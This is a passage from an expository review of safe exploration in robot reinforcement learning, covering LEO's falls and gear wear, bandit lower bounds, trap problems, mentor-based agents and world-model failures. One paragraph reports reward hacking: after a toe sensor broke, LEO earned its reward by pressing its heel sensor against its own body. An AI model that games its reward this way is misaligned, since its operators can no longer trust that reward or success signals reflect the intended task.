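| Within one voltage level of the previous action | 1.9 | 5,099 | 1,824 |
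| Within two voltage levels of the previous action | 4.9 | 2,962 | 1,930 |
| Within one voltage level, with time-correlated noise on every step | 2.9 | 12,435 | 2,811 |

Keeping each action close to the previous one almost eliminated wear, because the motors reversed less often. But the robot fell 44 per cent more often than with epsilon-greedy. Koryakovskiy and colleagues suggest that a robot that is losing its balance may need to reverse a motor immediately. LEO's motors had seven voltage levels, from full power in one direction to full power in the other. An agent that can move only one level at a time needs six decisions, or 0.2 seconds, to reverse a motor fully. Allowing two levels at a time halved this delay and reduced falls by 42 per cent, but wear rose to more than two and a half times its previous level.

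Meijdam, who introduced the restriction, had not found this problem in an earlier simulation of LEO. There, the restriction increased the gears' predicted life 108-fold, to about 11 hours, without clearly changing how often the robot fell. That study had only 15 runs. When Meijdam lifted the restriction after about two hours of learning, the robot began to fall more often on its exploratory steps, perhaps because it had not learned to recover from sudden random movements.

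The greedy agent, which never acted at random, still fell 1,984 times. Random actions can therefore account for fewer than half of the falls under epsilon-greedy, and most of the rest probably happened because the agent had not yet learned which actions were bad. The greedy agent also wore out about 69 gears, compared with 79 for epsilon-greedy, but its figure varied so much between runs that the difference may be due to chance.

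Adding time-correlated noise to every action gave the highest reward and by far the most falls. The robot also learned to lift its legs high and take large steps, so its foot was moving at 0.87 metres per second just before landing, compared with 0.66 under epsilon-greedy exploration. Koryakovskiy and colleagues expect the faster landings to cause more damage, which their fatigue figures don't include.

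When the agent used time-correlated noise only on its exploratory steps, it fell about 40 per cent less often than with epsilon-greedy, with about the same wear and reward. Koryakovskiy and colleagues therefore advise against using epsilon-greedy on a real robot. They also tried softmax, which had reduced falls in van Diepen's pole task, but found no temperature at which it did better than always taking the action with the highest estimated value.

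None of the nine methods minimised both falls and wear, so the best choice depends on how much damage each does. Compared with epsilon-greedy, staying within one voltage level saves about 77 gears but adds about 1,570 falls, so it reduces total damage only if replacing a gear is worse than about 20 falls. If real gears last 40 times longer than the model predicts, as they did in Meijdam's bench test, the restriction saves only about two gears, and it reduces total damage only if replacing a gear is worse than about 800 falls.

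Koryakovskiy and colleagues recommend the restriction for LEO because its aluminium gears break easily, and they add that hardened steel gears would be more robust. Reducing falls would make more sense for a robot with stronger gears, or for a taller one that falls harder. Reducing both kinds of damage would require an agent that learns faster.

### How damage disrupts learning

Damage also makes the agent's earlier experience less useful, because Q-values learned with one body can become wrong when that body changes. If a hip motor weakens, for example, a stride that used to keep the robot upright may make it fall. The agent then has to learn the stride's new value by falling.

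LEO's behaviour changed even when nothing broke. Under the fixed walking program, it could at first take 50 or more steps without falling. After about half an hour, its motors had heated to around 75°C and it typically fell after five steps. It walked well again once the motors had cooled. Schuitema corrected for the heating by adjusting the voltage to the temperature, which worked up to about 70°C.

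To measure slower changes, Schuitema recorded LEO's movements every 20 minutes during the eight-hour walk and used each recording to predict the movements in the others. The prediction errors roughly tripled as the time between recordings increased, probably mainly because of the failing sensor in the right ankle.

Repairs can change the robot too. The angle sensors in LEO's motors could be wrong by up to 10 degrees, and each motor had its own pattern of errors. An agent can learn to work with a constant error, but a replacement motor would give it different readings for the same posture. Schuitema therefore measured every motor's errors and corrected for them. Without such corrections, a replay memory would mix experience from the old and new motors.

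A broken sensor can also make failure look like success. In the stair task, the agent earned its reward when sensors in both the heel and the toe detected contact. In one run, the toe sensor broke and always reported contact. While the researchers were on a coffee break, LEO learned to press the heel sensor by swinging its leg backward against its own body.

Falls that the agent did not cause can also mislead it. Schuitema gave a simple simulated walker a random push about once every six steps. After the same amount of practice, a walker that learned from the pushes performed about half as well as one that left them out of its updates. The agent wrongly attributes the effect of a push to whatever it did just beforehand, and a part that suddenly gives way could cause the same mistake. Brief sensor errors in one of every 50 readings made no detectable difference.

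Designers can let the agent keep adapting as the robot wears, but Schuitema warns that an agent that continues to train on a worn robot can overwrite what it learned earlier and damage the machine further. The control software should therefore be able to detect unusual behaviour and call for maintenance.

### Resets without people

Even an undamaged robot may need help before it can try again. *The ingredients of real world robotic reinforcement learning* (Gupta, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) points out that most learning algorithms assume something returns the agent to a starting position after each attempt. Earlier researchers built special equipment to do this for real robots. Without resets, an agent can get stuck in one state for a long time. It also stops practising once it reaches its goal, because it does best by staying there.

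Gupta and colleagues trained a second policy to move the robot and its objects into states it had rarely visited. The robot alternated between this policy and the task policy, so it kept practising from new positions. A three-fingered hand learned to sort beads and turn a valve this way, training overnight with nobody present.

The method replaces a person only if the robot can undo what it has done, so it would not help if a bead rolled out of reach or a finger broke. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that their system works mostly in a small space on fairly simple tasks, and they list safe operation over long periods as an unsolved problem. If a robot destroys itself, what it learned from that mistake can be used only if someone copies its data to another robot.

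### A drone that crashed on purpose

Where failures do little harm, researchers can collect them deliberately. In *Learning to Fly by Crashing*, Gandhi, Pinto and Gupta (2017) crashed a small, inexpensive drone about 11,500 times in 20 indoor environments. On each flight, the drone flew in a random direction until it hit something. The researchers labelled camera images from shortly before each crash as unsafe and images from earlier in the same flight as safe. They then trained a neural network to tell the two apart, and the drone used it to decide whether to fly straight or turn.

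The drone did not adjust its behaviour after each crash, so this is not reinforcement learning in the sense used for LEO. But a single crash is enough to label a whole series of earlier images as dangerous, whereas Q-learning has to pass a penalty back to earlier states one step at a time.

The method made each failure less damaging but did not reduce the number of failures during data collection. It suited a light drone that could hit a wall and fly again. LEO's designers also tried to limit the damage from falls, using a small body and foam pads, but the gearboxes still could not withstand the learning.

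### Faster training on recent robots

More recent robots have learned useful skills on real hardware in far less time than LEO would have needed. Smith and colleagues' Go1 learned to walk in about 20 minutes. A legged robot with a recovery policy fell fewer than five times while practising on two legs.

Robot arms can now learn quickly too. In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained arms to insert computer parts, fit a timing belt and do other delicate tasks. Most tasks took 1 to 2.5 hours of training on the real robot, and the arms then succeeded almost every time. The agent started with demonstrations, and a person could take control whenever it was about to go wrong. The agent learned from these corrections and needed fewer as training went on.

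Two-legged robots are harder to protect because they fall easily. *Robot-Trains-Robot* (Hu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) used a robot arm to support a small humanoid while it learned. The arm protected the humanoid from falls, detected failed attempts and put it back in position, so people rarely had to step in. The humanoid improved a walking policy first learned in a simulator. It also learned from scratch to swing itself while hanging from the arm, where it could not fall to the ground.

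Some of the improvement comes from algorithms that learn more from each step by reusing stored experience. The rest comes largely from prior knowledge and physical protection, such as demonstrations, simulators, limits on movement, and people or machines that step in before the robot is damaged. The estimate of 5,000 falls for LEO was for an agent that started with no knowledge of walking and directly set the voltages of three motors. The newer robots had different bodies and tasks, and most had much more help, so their results don't show how many times such an agent would fall today.

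## Limits that no learning rule removes

Recent robots fall less often largely because people and machines help them. A better learning rule could also prevent failures by carrying penalties back to earlier states sooner or exploring more carefully, but it can't supply experience the agent has never had. The agent may need thousands of trials to notice a hazard that rarely causes harm, and it can't try again after a hazard that destroys it.

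### How many trials a rare hazard takes

Suppose a delivery robot has a fixed probability *p* of falling each time it goes through a certain doorway. On average, its first fall comes on passage 1/*p*. If *p* is 0.001, that is the 1,000th passage, but the timing varies widely. Half of such robots would fall within 693 passages, while 37 per cent would complete 1,000 without a fall.

A run of safe passages is weak evidence of safety. If each passage has an independent probability *p* of failure, the probability of *n* safe passages in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which drops to 5 per cent when *np* is about 3. After *n* safe passages, the robot can therefore rule out only failure probabilities above about 3/*n* with 95 per cent confidence.

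After 30 safe passages, the robot's risk of falling on each passage could still be nearly 10 per cent, and after 1,000 it could still be 0.3 per cent. To show that the risk is no higher than 0.1 per cent, the robot needs about 3,000 safe passages in a row, which would take 150 days at 20 a day. If the risk is 0.1 per cent, the robot has a 95 per cent chance of falling at least once in those 3,000 passages.

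A team of 100 robots could make 3,000 passages in a day and a half, but the expected number of falls would be the same. The calculation also holds only if the risk stays constant, so a safe record from the summer may not apply to an icy doorstep.

### Why a good rule keeps trying worse options

Now suppose there is a second doorway, where the risk of falling is 0.002, and the robot doesn't know which doorway is safer. Researchers call a repeated choice among options with random results a multi-armed bandit, after slot machines. Lai and Robbins (1985), in *Asymptotically Efficient Adaptive Allocation Rules*, proved that any rule that does well on all such problems must keep choosing the worse option from time to time. For the two doorways, their lower bound is

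$$\liminf_{n \to \infty} \frac{E[N_n]}{\ln n} \ge \frac{1}{D(q, p)}, \qquad D(q, p) = q \ln\frac{q}{p} + (1 - q) \ln\frac{1 - q}{1 - p}$$

Here *p* is the risk at the safer doorway, *q* is the risk at the worse one, and *E[Nₙ]* is the average number of times the robot uses the worse doorway in *n* passages. *D*, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how easily the robot can use its results to tell the two risks apart. A rule "does well" if its average number of wrong choices grows more slowly than any positive power of *n*, whatever the two risks are.

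With risks of 0.001 and 0.002, *D* is about 0.00039. In the long run, each time the total number of passages grows tenfold, the robot must go through the worse doorway about 6,000 more times. It falls about 12 times on those passages, six more than it would at the safer doorway.

The robot can't stop checking because a bad record may be bad luck. Suppose it abandons a doorway after *m* passages in which it fell at a rate of 0.002. Even if that doorway were slightly safer than the other one, it would produce such a record with a probability of roughly *e* to the power −*mD*. The robot would then have made the lasting mistake behind the hot stove effect, and would lose a little on every later passage. Its expected loss over *n* passages is therefore proportional to *n* times that probability. To keep this loss from growing with *n*, *m* must be at least ln *n* divided by *D*, which is the bound.

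A logarithm grows slowly, so a good rule still prevents many falls. Over ten million passages, the bound is about 42,000 uses of the worse doorway. An epsilon-greedy robot with ε at 0.1 would use it about 500,000 times, even if it always ranked the two doorways correctly.

A learning rule can avoid the bound if it doesn't have to do well on every problem. For example, a robot that always uses the left doorway never tries a worse one on the right, but it also keeps using the left doorway forever when that one is worse.

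### The two-lever problem

The robot can fall in the doorway and try again, but an agent that enters a trap cannot. Kosoy extends the earlier example of a trap, which had one good action and one ruinous one, by adding a second possible world where the outcomes of the two actions are swapped.

Suppose an agent has two levers. One pays 1 at every step, the other destroys the agent, and the agent can't tell from its observations which is which. If it pulls the left lever first with probability *x*, its average loss over *T* steps is (1 − *x*)*T* in the world where the left lever pays and *xT* in the other. When *x* is one half, it loses an average of half the available reward in both worlds. Any other value of *x* lowers the loss in one world and raises it in the other.

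A larger penalty, a longer return or a better replay memory would not help, because the agent can use them only after it gets a result, and its first result comes after the only choice that matters.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) calls this the "Heaven or Hell" problem and shows that every useful guarantee for learning in such environments depends on a further assumption. A common assumption is that someone resets the agent after each attempt, in which case it pulls the wrong lever at most once.

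Other guarantees compare the agent with the best policy from its current state, which is a more forgiving measure. An agent that has pulled the wrong lever then counts as successful, because nothing it could do now would earn more. Kosoy notes that algorithms designed to do well by this measure across a wide enough range of environments eventually enter every trap they encounter.

### Why asymptotically optimal agents destroy themselves

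An agent facing the two levers has an even chance of surviving, but an agent that must find the best policy may have no chance over an unlimited lifetime. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) studies agents that are asymptotically optimal in every computable environment, meaning one whose probabilities a computer program can calculate. In each of these environments, the agent's expected future reward must, with probability 1, approach that of the best policy from its current position. An agent in a trap can meet this standard, since the best policy there may do no better.

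The theorem also requires a "No Heaven" assumption, that no course of action in the agent's actual environment brings nearly the highest possible reward forever. An agent that had found such a course of action could stop exploring without losing anything.

Under these conditions, any given event will, with probability 1, either happen or become inaccessible. An event is inaccessible if the agent no longer gets recurring, recognisable opportunities to cause it with some minimum probability. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent either is destroyed or loses the ability to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, because an agent would have to be severely restricted to lose an ability that even a pen gives a person.

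The proof shows that the agent must try everything. Suppose it passes a motorway every day but has run across it only five times, and will never do so again. A second environment could be identical to the real one until the sixth crossing, after which every reward is the highest possible. The agent can't tell the two environments apart without crossing again. In the second one, the best policy is to cross, so an agent that never crosses again keeps falling short of that policy by a fixed amount. The agent is therefore not asymptotically optimal in that environment, which contradicts the starting assumption.

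The same argument applies to every later crossing and to every other plan that a computer program could carry out. The agent therefore tries each plan infinitely often in any situation that keeps recurring. If each crossing has at least a 1 per cent chance of destroying the agent, its chance of survival falls below 1 per cent within 500 crossings and approaches zero as the crossings continue.

A second theorem extends this result to agents that approach the best performance only on average over time, if opportunities for destruction keep occurring in at least a fixed share of steps.

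Neither theorem gives a timescale, so a robot might finish its working life long before it came to harm. The theorems also don't apply to an agent that can rule out some environments in advance, such as one that knows that no motorway leads to endless reward. They don't cover epsilon-greedy agents either, because these can miss very rare patterns and so are not asymptotically optimal in every computable environment. But with a fixed ε, epsilon-greedy agents still try every short plan repeatedly, so they face the same danger.

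An agent can stop exploring if it accepts less than optimal performance. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a Bayesian agent, which assigns a probability to each possible environment and maximises its expected reward. One action always earns 0.5. The other either earns 0 forever or earns 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on. The agent assigns a probability of one half to the second action earning 0 forever and one quarter to it earning 1 from the start. Its discount factor is 0.9.

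If earning 1 at every step is worth 1, never trying the second action is worth 0.5 and trying it once at the start is worth 0.5875, so exploring is worthwhile at first. But if the agent tries the second action at step 100 and earns 0, the probability that the action will never earn anything rises to 102 in 103. Another try is then worth at most about 0.455, less than the 0.5 from avoiding the action, so the agent should give up on it even though it might be missing a better policy.

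Cohen and colleagues consider this behaviour reasonable. One of them recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough, and being bothered that he could never safely find out.

Stopping doesn't guarantee safety either. A Bayesian agent that considers the two levers equally likely to be the good one still has to guess. Whether it avoids a trap depends on the probabilities it starts with, which are a form of prior knowledge.

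### Keeping a way back

Many guarantees assume ergodicity, which means the agent can recover from any mistake, though it may still make many. Moldovan and Abbeel drop this assumption for the whole environment and instead restrict the agent to policies that let it return to its starting state with a probability δ (delta) that the designers choose.

Suppose someone recalls the agent at a random time *T*. An outbound policy *πₒ* is δ-safe if there is a return policy *πᵣ* such that

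$$E_\beta\, E_{s_0,\pi_o}\left[ E_{S_T,\pi_r}\left[ B_{s_0} \right] \right] \ge \delta$$

The agent starts in state *s₀* and is in state *S_T* when it is recalled. *B* is 1 if the agent gets home and 0 otherwise. The outermost average is over β, the agent's belief about which environment it is in.

The definition applies to whole policies because a list of safe states would not account for risk that accumulates over repeated visits. If a robot has a 0.001 risk of permanent breakdown each time it passes through a doorway, a policy with one passage meets a safety level of 0.99. A policy with 1,000 passages through the same doorway does not, because the robot's chance of getting home falls to 37 per cent.

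The return policy must also work when the agent doesn't know which environment it is in. Moldovan and Abbeel give an example with two equally likely environments. Both have a way home, but it goes up in one and left in the other. The agent can be certain that a way home exists without knowing which direction to take. If the wrong direction leads to a trap, the agent has the same problem as with the two levers.

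Even deciding whether any δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the task. Moldovan and Abbeel prove this by turning a standard logic problem, 3SAT, into a map. Each path is open only if a certain statement is true, and the agent can get home only if some assignment of true and false to these statements satisfies the whole formula, so checking whether the agent could ever get home means solving the logic problem.

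Their practical algorithm uses a stricter condition that is easier to calculate. It replaces the many possible environments with an average one and subtracts a penalty wherever the agent is uncertain about the result of an action. Every policy that meets this condition is δ-safe, but the agent may also reject some safe policies.

They tested it on a simulated rover exploring a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars. The rover could drive down slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only 5 degrees, so it could get trapped in a crater. The table shows how much each rover reduced, in 15,000 steps, its uncertainty about terrain heights, measured as a fall in entropy.

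| Required probability of being able to return | Reduction in uncertainty |
|---|---|
| 0.98 | 7,680 |
| 0.90 | 12,660 |
| 0.70 | 35,975 |
| No requirement | 3,214 |

The rover with no safety requirement learned the least because it soon got stuck in a crater. The other rovers could explore more when they were allowed to take more risk. No policy could meet a required safety level of 1.0 on this terrain.

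The rover started with height measurements from a satellite and could measure nearby slopes before driving onto them. Moldovan and Abbeel consider learning about states before visiting them critical for safety. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) describes a method with similar guarantees that needs less computation, but its agent must start from a set of states already known to be safe.

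An agent can't measure anything in advance to distinguish two levers that look identical. If it could wait, and were required to have at least a 0.9 probability of being able to return, it would refuse both levers, because each gives it only a 50 per cent chance.

### Hazards that one failure identifies

An agent that can survive a failure benefits greatly when one failure is enough to prove an action unsafe. *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) studies agents that receive a damage signal, which is 1 after an unsafe event and 0 otherwise. In the strictest version of the problem, safe actions never cause damage, so the agent can permanently discard any action at the first sign of damage without losing a safe one.

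If an agent discards an action the first time it causes damage, it will try an action that causes damage with probability *p* an average of 1/*p* times. When *p* is 0.001, that is 1,000 tries but only one harm. With three unsafe actions, the agent suffers at most three harms, however long it continues. Shperberg and colleagues' list of forbidden actions limits failures in the same way.

This doesn't contradict Lai and Robbins. If the safer doorway has no risk, *D* in their formula is infinite, and the bound no longer requires the robot to return to the worse one. A single fall proves that a doorway is not risk-free, so the robot doesn't need to try that doorway again to rule out bad luck.

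The advantage disappears once designers accept a small risk. One fall then no longer shows that a doorway is unacceptable, because even an acceptable one causes a fall occasionally. Castellano and colleagues use a statistical test that compares the record so far with what an acceptable action would produce. Suppose the designers want to reject doorways with a risk above 0.002, with at most a 5 per cent chance of wrongly rejecting one with a risk of 0.001 or less. For a doorway just over the limit, the test takes roughly 7,700 passages on average, including about 15 falls. It takes fewer passages to reject a more dangerous doorway.

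Delayed damage also makes hazards harder to identify. For tasks with many states, Castellano and colleagues give each action a barrier value, which starts at 0 and drops to minus infinity once the agent knows the action is unsafe. As in Q-learning, a state takes the value of its best action, so it counts as unsafe only when every action in it is unsafe. Their upper bound on the expected number of samples grows with the longest delay between an unsafe action and its damage.

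That limit assumes that the agent can sample any action in any state directly. In the five-state corridor, such an agent would suffer damage only four times, once for each action in state 5, since it could test the earlier actions without continuing to the end. An agent that has to walk through the corridor would still fail 21 times. Castellano and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot avoid unsafe events during training because it has no model of the environment.

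### Asking a mentor

An agent can avoid even the first failure if someone shows it what to do. In the two-lever example, it needs only one demonstration from a person who knows which lever gives the reward.

Kosoy's agent can delegate any action to an advisor and watch what happens. The advisor must never take an action that leads to a trap, and it must have at least a small chance of taking the best action in every state, but it doesn't have to be an expert.

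The agent keeps a finite list of hypotheses, each describing a possible environment and how the advisor behaves in it. It plans as if one of these hypotheses were true, but takes an action itself only if the advisor would sometimes take that action under every hypothesis still on the list. Otherwise it delegates to the advisor. As it observes more, it drops hypotheses that become too unlikely.

Because the advisor never enters traps, any action it sometimes takes is safe. The agent can choose the best of these safe actions and outperform an advisor that picks among them at random. If the agent's planning period becomes 10,000 times longer, Kosoy's upper bound on the number of delegations grows only about tenfold, while the bound on average loss per step falls to about a tenth. The proof requires a finite number of states, actions and hypotheses.

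As an alternative to asymptotic optimality, Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which leaves all exploration to a mentor. The more Mentee expects to learn from watching, the more likely it is to hand over control. The probability that it does so falls to zero over time, and in the long run it performs at least as well as the mentor. Unlike Kosoy's guarantee, this one covers environments with infinitely many states, but it doesn't ensure that Mentee matches the best policy.

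The person who blocked dangerous moves in Saunders and colleagues' Atari experiments had to recognise every dangerous action the agent might attempt, whereas a mentor only has to act safely. Cohen and colleagues expect this difference to matter in complex environments, where people may avoid some disasters only because they would never think of the actions that cause them.

Because real states rarely repeat exactly, the agent also needs to know when advice from one state applies in another. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, assume that it usually applies in similar states:

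$$\left| \mu(s, \pi^m(s)) - \mu(s, \pi^m(s')) \right| \le L\, \lVert s - s' \rVert$$

Here *μ* (mu) is the probability of avoiding catastrophe on a given step, and *πᵐ(s)* is the action the mentor would take in state *s*. Under the formula, using advice from another state, *s′*, raises the risk of catastrophe by at most a constant *L* times the distance between the two states.

The agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe is the product of its chances on every step, so small risks add up. If it has a 0.999 chance of avoiding catastrophe on each step, it has only a 37 per cent chance of getting through 1,000 steps. A low average rate of mistakes is therefore not enough, and the agent's total risk has to approach the mentor's.

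Plaut and colleagues prove that, even with the assumption about similar states, an agent in the worst case either keeps asking for help at a steady rate or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. This holds even if the mentor could avoid catastrophe with certainty. If the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn in ordinary conditions, an agent can make both its rate of asking and its extra risk compared with the mentor approach zero as the number of steps grows.

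The 2025 paper by Plaut and colleagues extends this result to agents that must also earn rewards. Their agent works out what it would do by itself, then looks for an earlier state where the mentor recommended the same action. If no such state is close enough to the current one, the agent asks the mentor what to do.

The number of questions grows roughly as *T* to the power (2*n* + 1)/(2*n* + 2), where *T* is the number of steps and *n* is the number of dimensions needed to describe a state. Ignoring constants, an agent would ask about 32,000 questions over a million steps with one dimension, 100,000 with two and 530,000 with ten. The Go1 robot's joint angles alone take twelve dimensions, so an agent like it might have to ask on more than half of its steps.

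Plaut and colleagues say their algorithm is not ready for practical use. It must measure the distance between states perfectly, which amounts to always knowing when a situation is unfamiliar. That remains a major unsolved problem. They would also like agents to learn from bad but non-catastrophic experiences, as people do when food poisoning makes them more careful, but their model doesn't include this.

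An agent without a mentor may still be able to decline to act. In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2025) consider an agent that sees a new situation at each step and can either do nothing, which always earns 0, or follow a policy it has already learned. That policy works well in one familiar situation but could do unlimited harm elsewhere. They assume that the policy's reward changes by at most *L* for each unit of distance between situations, so at a distance of 5 from the familiar situation, the reward can be at most 5*L* lower.

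An agent can limit its losses by acting only near a familiar situation. Liaw and Plaut's algorithm sets a trusted region, which is larger when the agent has more steps ahead of it. It also has the agent stop acting wherever results show that the policy is harmful. If situations are drawn at random from a fixed distribution, the average loss per step approaches zero.

They also show that, for some distributions and rewards, an agent without this caution, which always acts on the first step, has an infinite expected loss. But caution can't help an agent that sees only situations far from the familiar one, because it has no safe place to start learning. Like Plaut and colleagues' agent, the cautious agent needs far more experience as the number of dimensions grows.

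### Reversibility as a warning sign

Many dangerous actions are hard to undo, so an agent might learn to avoid danger by avoiding whatever it can't reverse. No one would then have to define a collision or a fall for it. *Don't Do Things You Can't Undo* (Kruusmaa, Gavshin and Eppendahl, 2007) tested this idea on a Khepera II, a small two-wheeled robot with eight proximity sensors.

The robot took an action, such as a short step forward, and then the opposite action. If its sensor readings returned to nearly their original values, it recorded the first action as reversible. When the robot pushed an object and then backed up to its starting point, the object stayed where it had been pushed. It was now further away than before, so the robot recorded the push as irreversible.

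Kruusmaa and colleagues used these records to predict collisions. For each new action, the robot found the most similar earlier case and predicted a collision if that case had been irreversible. They compared this method with a simple reinforcement learner that received a reward for moving and a penalty of −5 for each collision.

When the robot moved only forwards and backwards, both methods reached about 80 per cent correct predictions within 200 to 300 steps. When it could also turn, both took about 2,000 steps to settle. The reinforcement learner was slightly faster in a small triangular enclosure, but it received feedback on every step, while the robot could test a reversal only on every third step.

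Reversibility worked about as well as a penalty designed for collisions, but the robot still had to collide. It moved at random throughout the experiment and learned which actions were irreversible by taking them. The researchers also had to tell it which action should reverse each of the others.

The signal failed when the robot's wheels got stuck on the uneven floor. Because the robot couldn't move, every action ended where it started, so all its actions looked perfectly reversible. The robot predicted no collisions while its motors were stalling. A robot in a trap could also mistake its actions for reversible ones, since nothing it does there changes its state.

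An action can also be harmful and easy to reverse, or harmless and impossible to reverse. LEO's gears wore a little each time a motor changed direction, even when the leg returned to the same position. Cutting a vegetable is irreversible, but a kitchen robot has to do it.

Agents can also estimate reversibility from the order of events. Plaut and colleagues describe a method that Grinsztajn and colleagues proposed in 2021. If one state appears before another in the agent's records but never after it, the agent infers that it probably can't go back from the second to the first. The method has no performance guarantee, and the agent needs examples of both states. An agent facing the two levers has no record of either outcome before its first pull.

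## Learning about bad states from models, simulators and records

An agent facing the two levers only needs to know which one would destroy it, and it can learn this without pulling either. A model might predict the result, or a simulator might let the agent pull the wrong lever without harm. The agent might also learn from a record of someone else pulling that lever, or from a person who looks at its plan and objects. If any of these sources is wrong, the agent will learn its errors too.

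### Imagining a few steps ahead

A model-based agent can learn about failures from its model's predictions instead of by failing in the real world. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2022) starts from the idea that many failures can be predicted only a few steps ahead, but that this is often enough to avoid them. For example, a driver who can always stop within three seconds needs to look only three seconds ahead to avoid a pedestrian. The method assumes that an agent that enters a dead end will fail within some maximum time, *H\**.

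In the agent's imagined version of the task, a failure lasts forever and brings a reward of −*C* at every step. An action that leads to a dead end can earn at most the highest reward, *r_max*, for *H\** steps before the penalties begin. An agent that stays safe earns at least the lowest reward, *r_min*, at every step. The safe choice is therefore always worth more if

$$C > \frac{r_{max} - r_{min}}{\gamma^{H^*}} - r_{max}$$

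With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ at 0.99, the penalty *C* must be above 0.11 if the longest delay before failure is 10 steps, 1.73 if it is 100 steps and about 151 if it is 500. The penalty must grow with the delay because discounting gives later failures less weight.

In the five-state corridor, a larger penalty made no difference because the untried actions still looked harmless. With an accurate model, the agent could simulate all 20 actions and never enter the corridor. But Thomas and colleagues' agent has to learn its model and begins by acting at random, so it can fail before the model is useful.

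The agent trains several neural networks to predict the results of its actions. It uses them to simulate ten steps ahead from states it has visited, then trains its policy on a mixture of 10 per cent real and 90 per cent simulated experience. The designers must specify which states count as failures, but the agent learns which states lead to them.

Thomas and colleagues tested the method on four simulated robots. Three had to move forward without falling, and the fourth had to do so without touching the ground with its head. Compared with four model-free safety methods, the method earned similar or higher rewards with "a fraction of the violations". The paper plots the failures without giving totals, so the exact reduction is unclear. The same algorithm without the penalty learned about as quickly but failed more often.

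Predicting more steps ahead reveals more dead ends, but each prediction builds on the last, so errors accumulate. If each step has a 98 per cent chance of being accurate, a ten-step prediction is accurate throughout 82 per cent of the time, and a 50-step prediction only 36 per cent.

Thomas and colleagues also prove that the agent will choose a safe action if, among other conditions, it plans for the worst outcome its models predict and the true outcome is always among their predictions. In the experiments, planning for the worst made the agent too cautious to explore well, so the team averaged the predictions instead, which the proof doesn't cover.

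### Where learned models go wrong

Suppose a robot has trained its model only on safe walks, during which it never leaned more than 15 degrees. If it uses the model to predict what happens at 28 degrees, the model has to extrapolate from cases in which the robot always recovered, so it may wrongly predict another recovery. This error is especially harmful because a robot planning with the model searches for the actions with the best predicted results, including those that look good only because the model is wrong.

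Recent robots often use world models, neural networks that predict what a robot's cameras and sensors will register after each action. *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (2026) argues that the errors of these models are concentrated in situations with little training data. It proposes collecting more data where the model is weak, and reports that as few as 50 recorded attempts were enough to adapt a model to a new environment. However, if the missing data are records of failures, a person or machine may have to fail in order to produce them.

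A world model fine-tuned only on successful demonstrations can still generate realistic failures. *Reinforcing Action Policies by Prophesying* (2025) describes one such model, Prophet, which predicted failures such as a robot arm stopping short of its target or drifting away after touching it. Prophet may have learned about such movements during its earlier, broader training.

Designers often guard against a model's errors by training several models and treating disagreement between them as a warning. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, show how this can fail. They trained a world model on 1,500 simulated drives, then added a slippery zone that made the car travel 1.5 times as fast. Inside the zone, the predictions still agreed but were all wrong, and the car hit an obstacle.

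Cao and Bansal's method compares each prediction with what the robot observes next. When the two differ, it evaluates a wider range of states the robot might be entering and bases its safety estimate on the worst of them. A cautious policy takes over if that state looks too dangerous. In the slippery zone, the prediction error rose sharply and the car steered away in time.

Cao and Bansal also tested the method on a real robot arm that had to tip a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. They had trained the method's world model on 350 successful and 150 failed attempts in which a person controlled the arm. In 480 test runs across four methods, they replayed recorded movements, some of which had originally ended in failure. When the robot received delayed camera images, their method rescued twice as many failing attempts as the best rival method.

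The method responds only after a prediction has gone wrong, so it would not help if the first error came too late for the robot to recover. Cao and Bansal acknowledge that it doesn't guarantee safety. A more cautious method, which treats every unfamiliar state as unsafe, had the fewest failures in one simulated test with a mismatched model, but it often left the robot stalled before it had finished its task.

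A world model can also discard information that the agent needs. It compresses camera images into a shorter description, and *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) notes that a safe situation and an unsafe one may get the same description. A system that blocks dangerous actions must then block an action in both situations or allow it in both. In the paper's comparison, systems with a separate network trained only to recognise safety blocked the fewest actions unnecessarily.

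Even a useful prediction may add only a little to what a robot's cameras already show. In *WAtcher* (2026), a hazard detector for robot arms had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on dangerous and safe cases) of 75.6 per cent using current camera views alone. Guessing would score 50 per cent. Adding the future that the robot's policy had predicted while choosing its action raised the score to 76.5 per cent. Predicting the result of the exact action the robot was about to take raised it to 81 per cent.

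### Starting from risky states in a simulator

Engineers usually build a simulator from known physics, so building it doesn't require the agent to fail in the real world. *Unified Perceptive Fall Safety for Humanoids* (2026) trained a policy for falling safely and getting up again in 4,096 parallel simulations, then used it on a real humanoid without further training.

A simulator can also start the agent anywhere. On the 25-step bridge, an agent had to survive the first 24 steps before it could learn about the last one, but in a simulator it could start on step 24.

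*Safe Reinforcement Learning Through Regret and State Restorations in Evaluation Stages* (Gros, Müller and colleagues, 2025) uses restarts to concentrate training where a policy does badly. The agent saves states that are unfamiliar or whose values it estimates poorly. At regular intervals, the system runs many simulated attempts from the saved states and compares the results with the best seen so far from similar states. One version then starts more training episodes from the states with the largest gap, while another replays experience from episodes that began in those states more often.

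Gros and colleagues tested their method on a racetrack where the car crashes if it hits a wall and its attempts to change speed sometimes fail. Ordinary deep Q-learning, which always started from the starting line, produced a policy that had a 50 per cent chance of finishing. An earlier restart method, Go-Explore, reached 65 per cent, and their method reached 74 per cent. The method requires designers to restore saved states, which is easy in a simulator but rarely possible with a real car.

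### When a policy leaves the simulator

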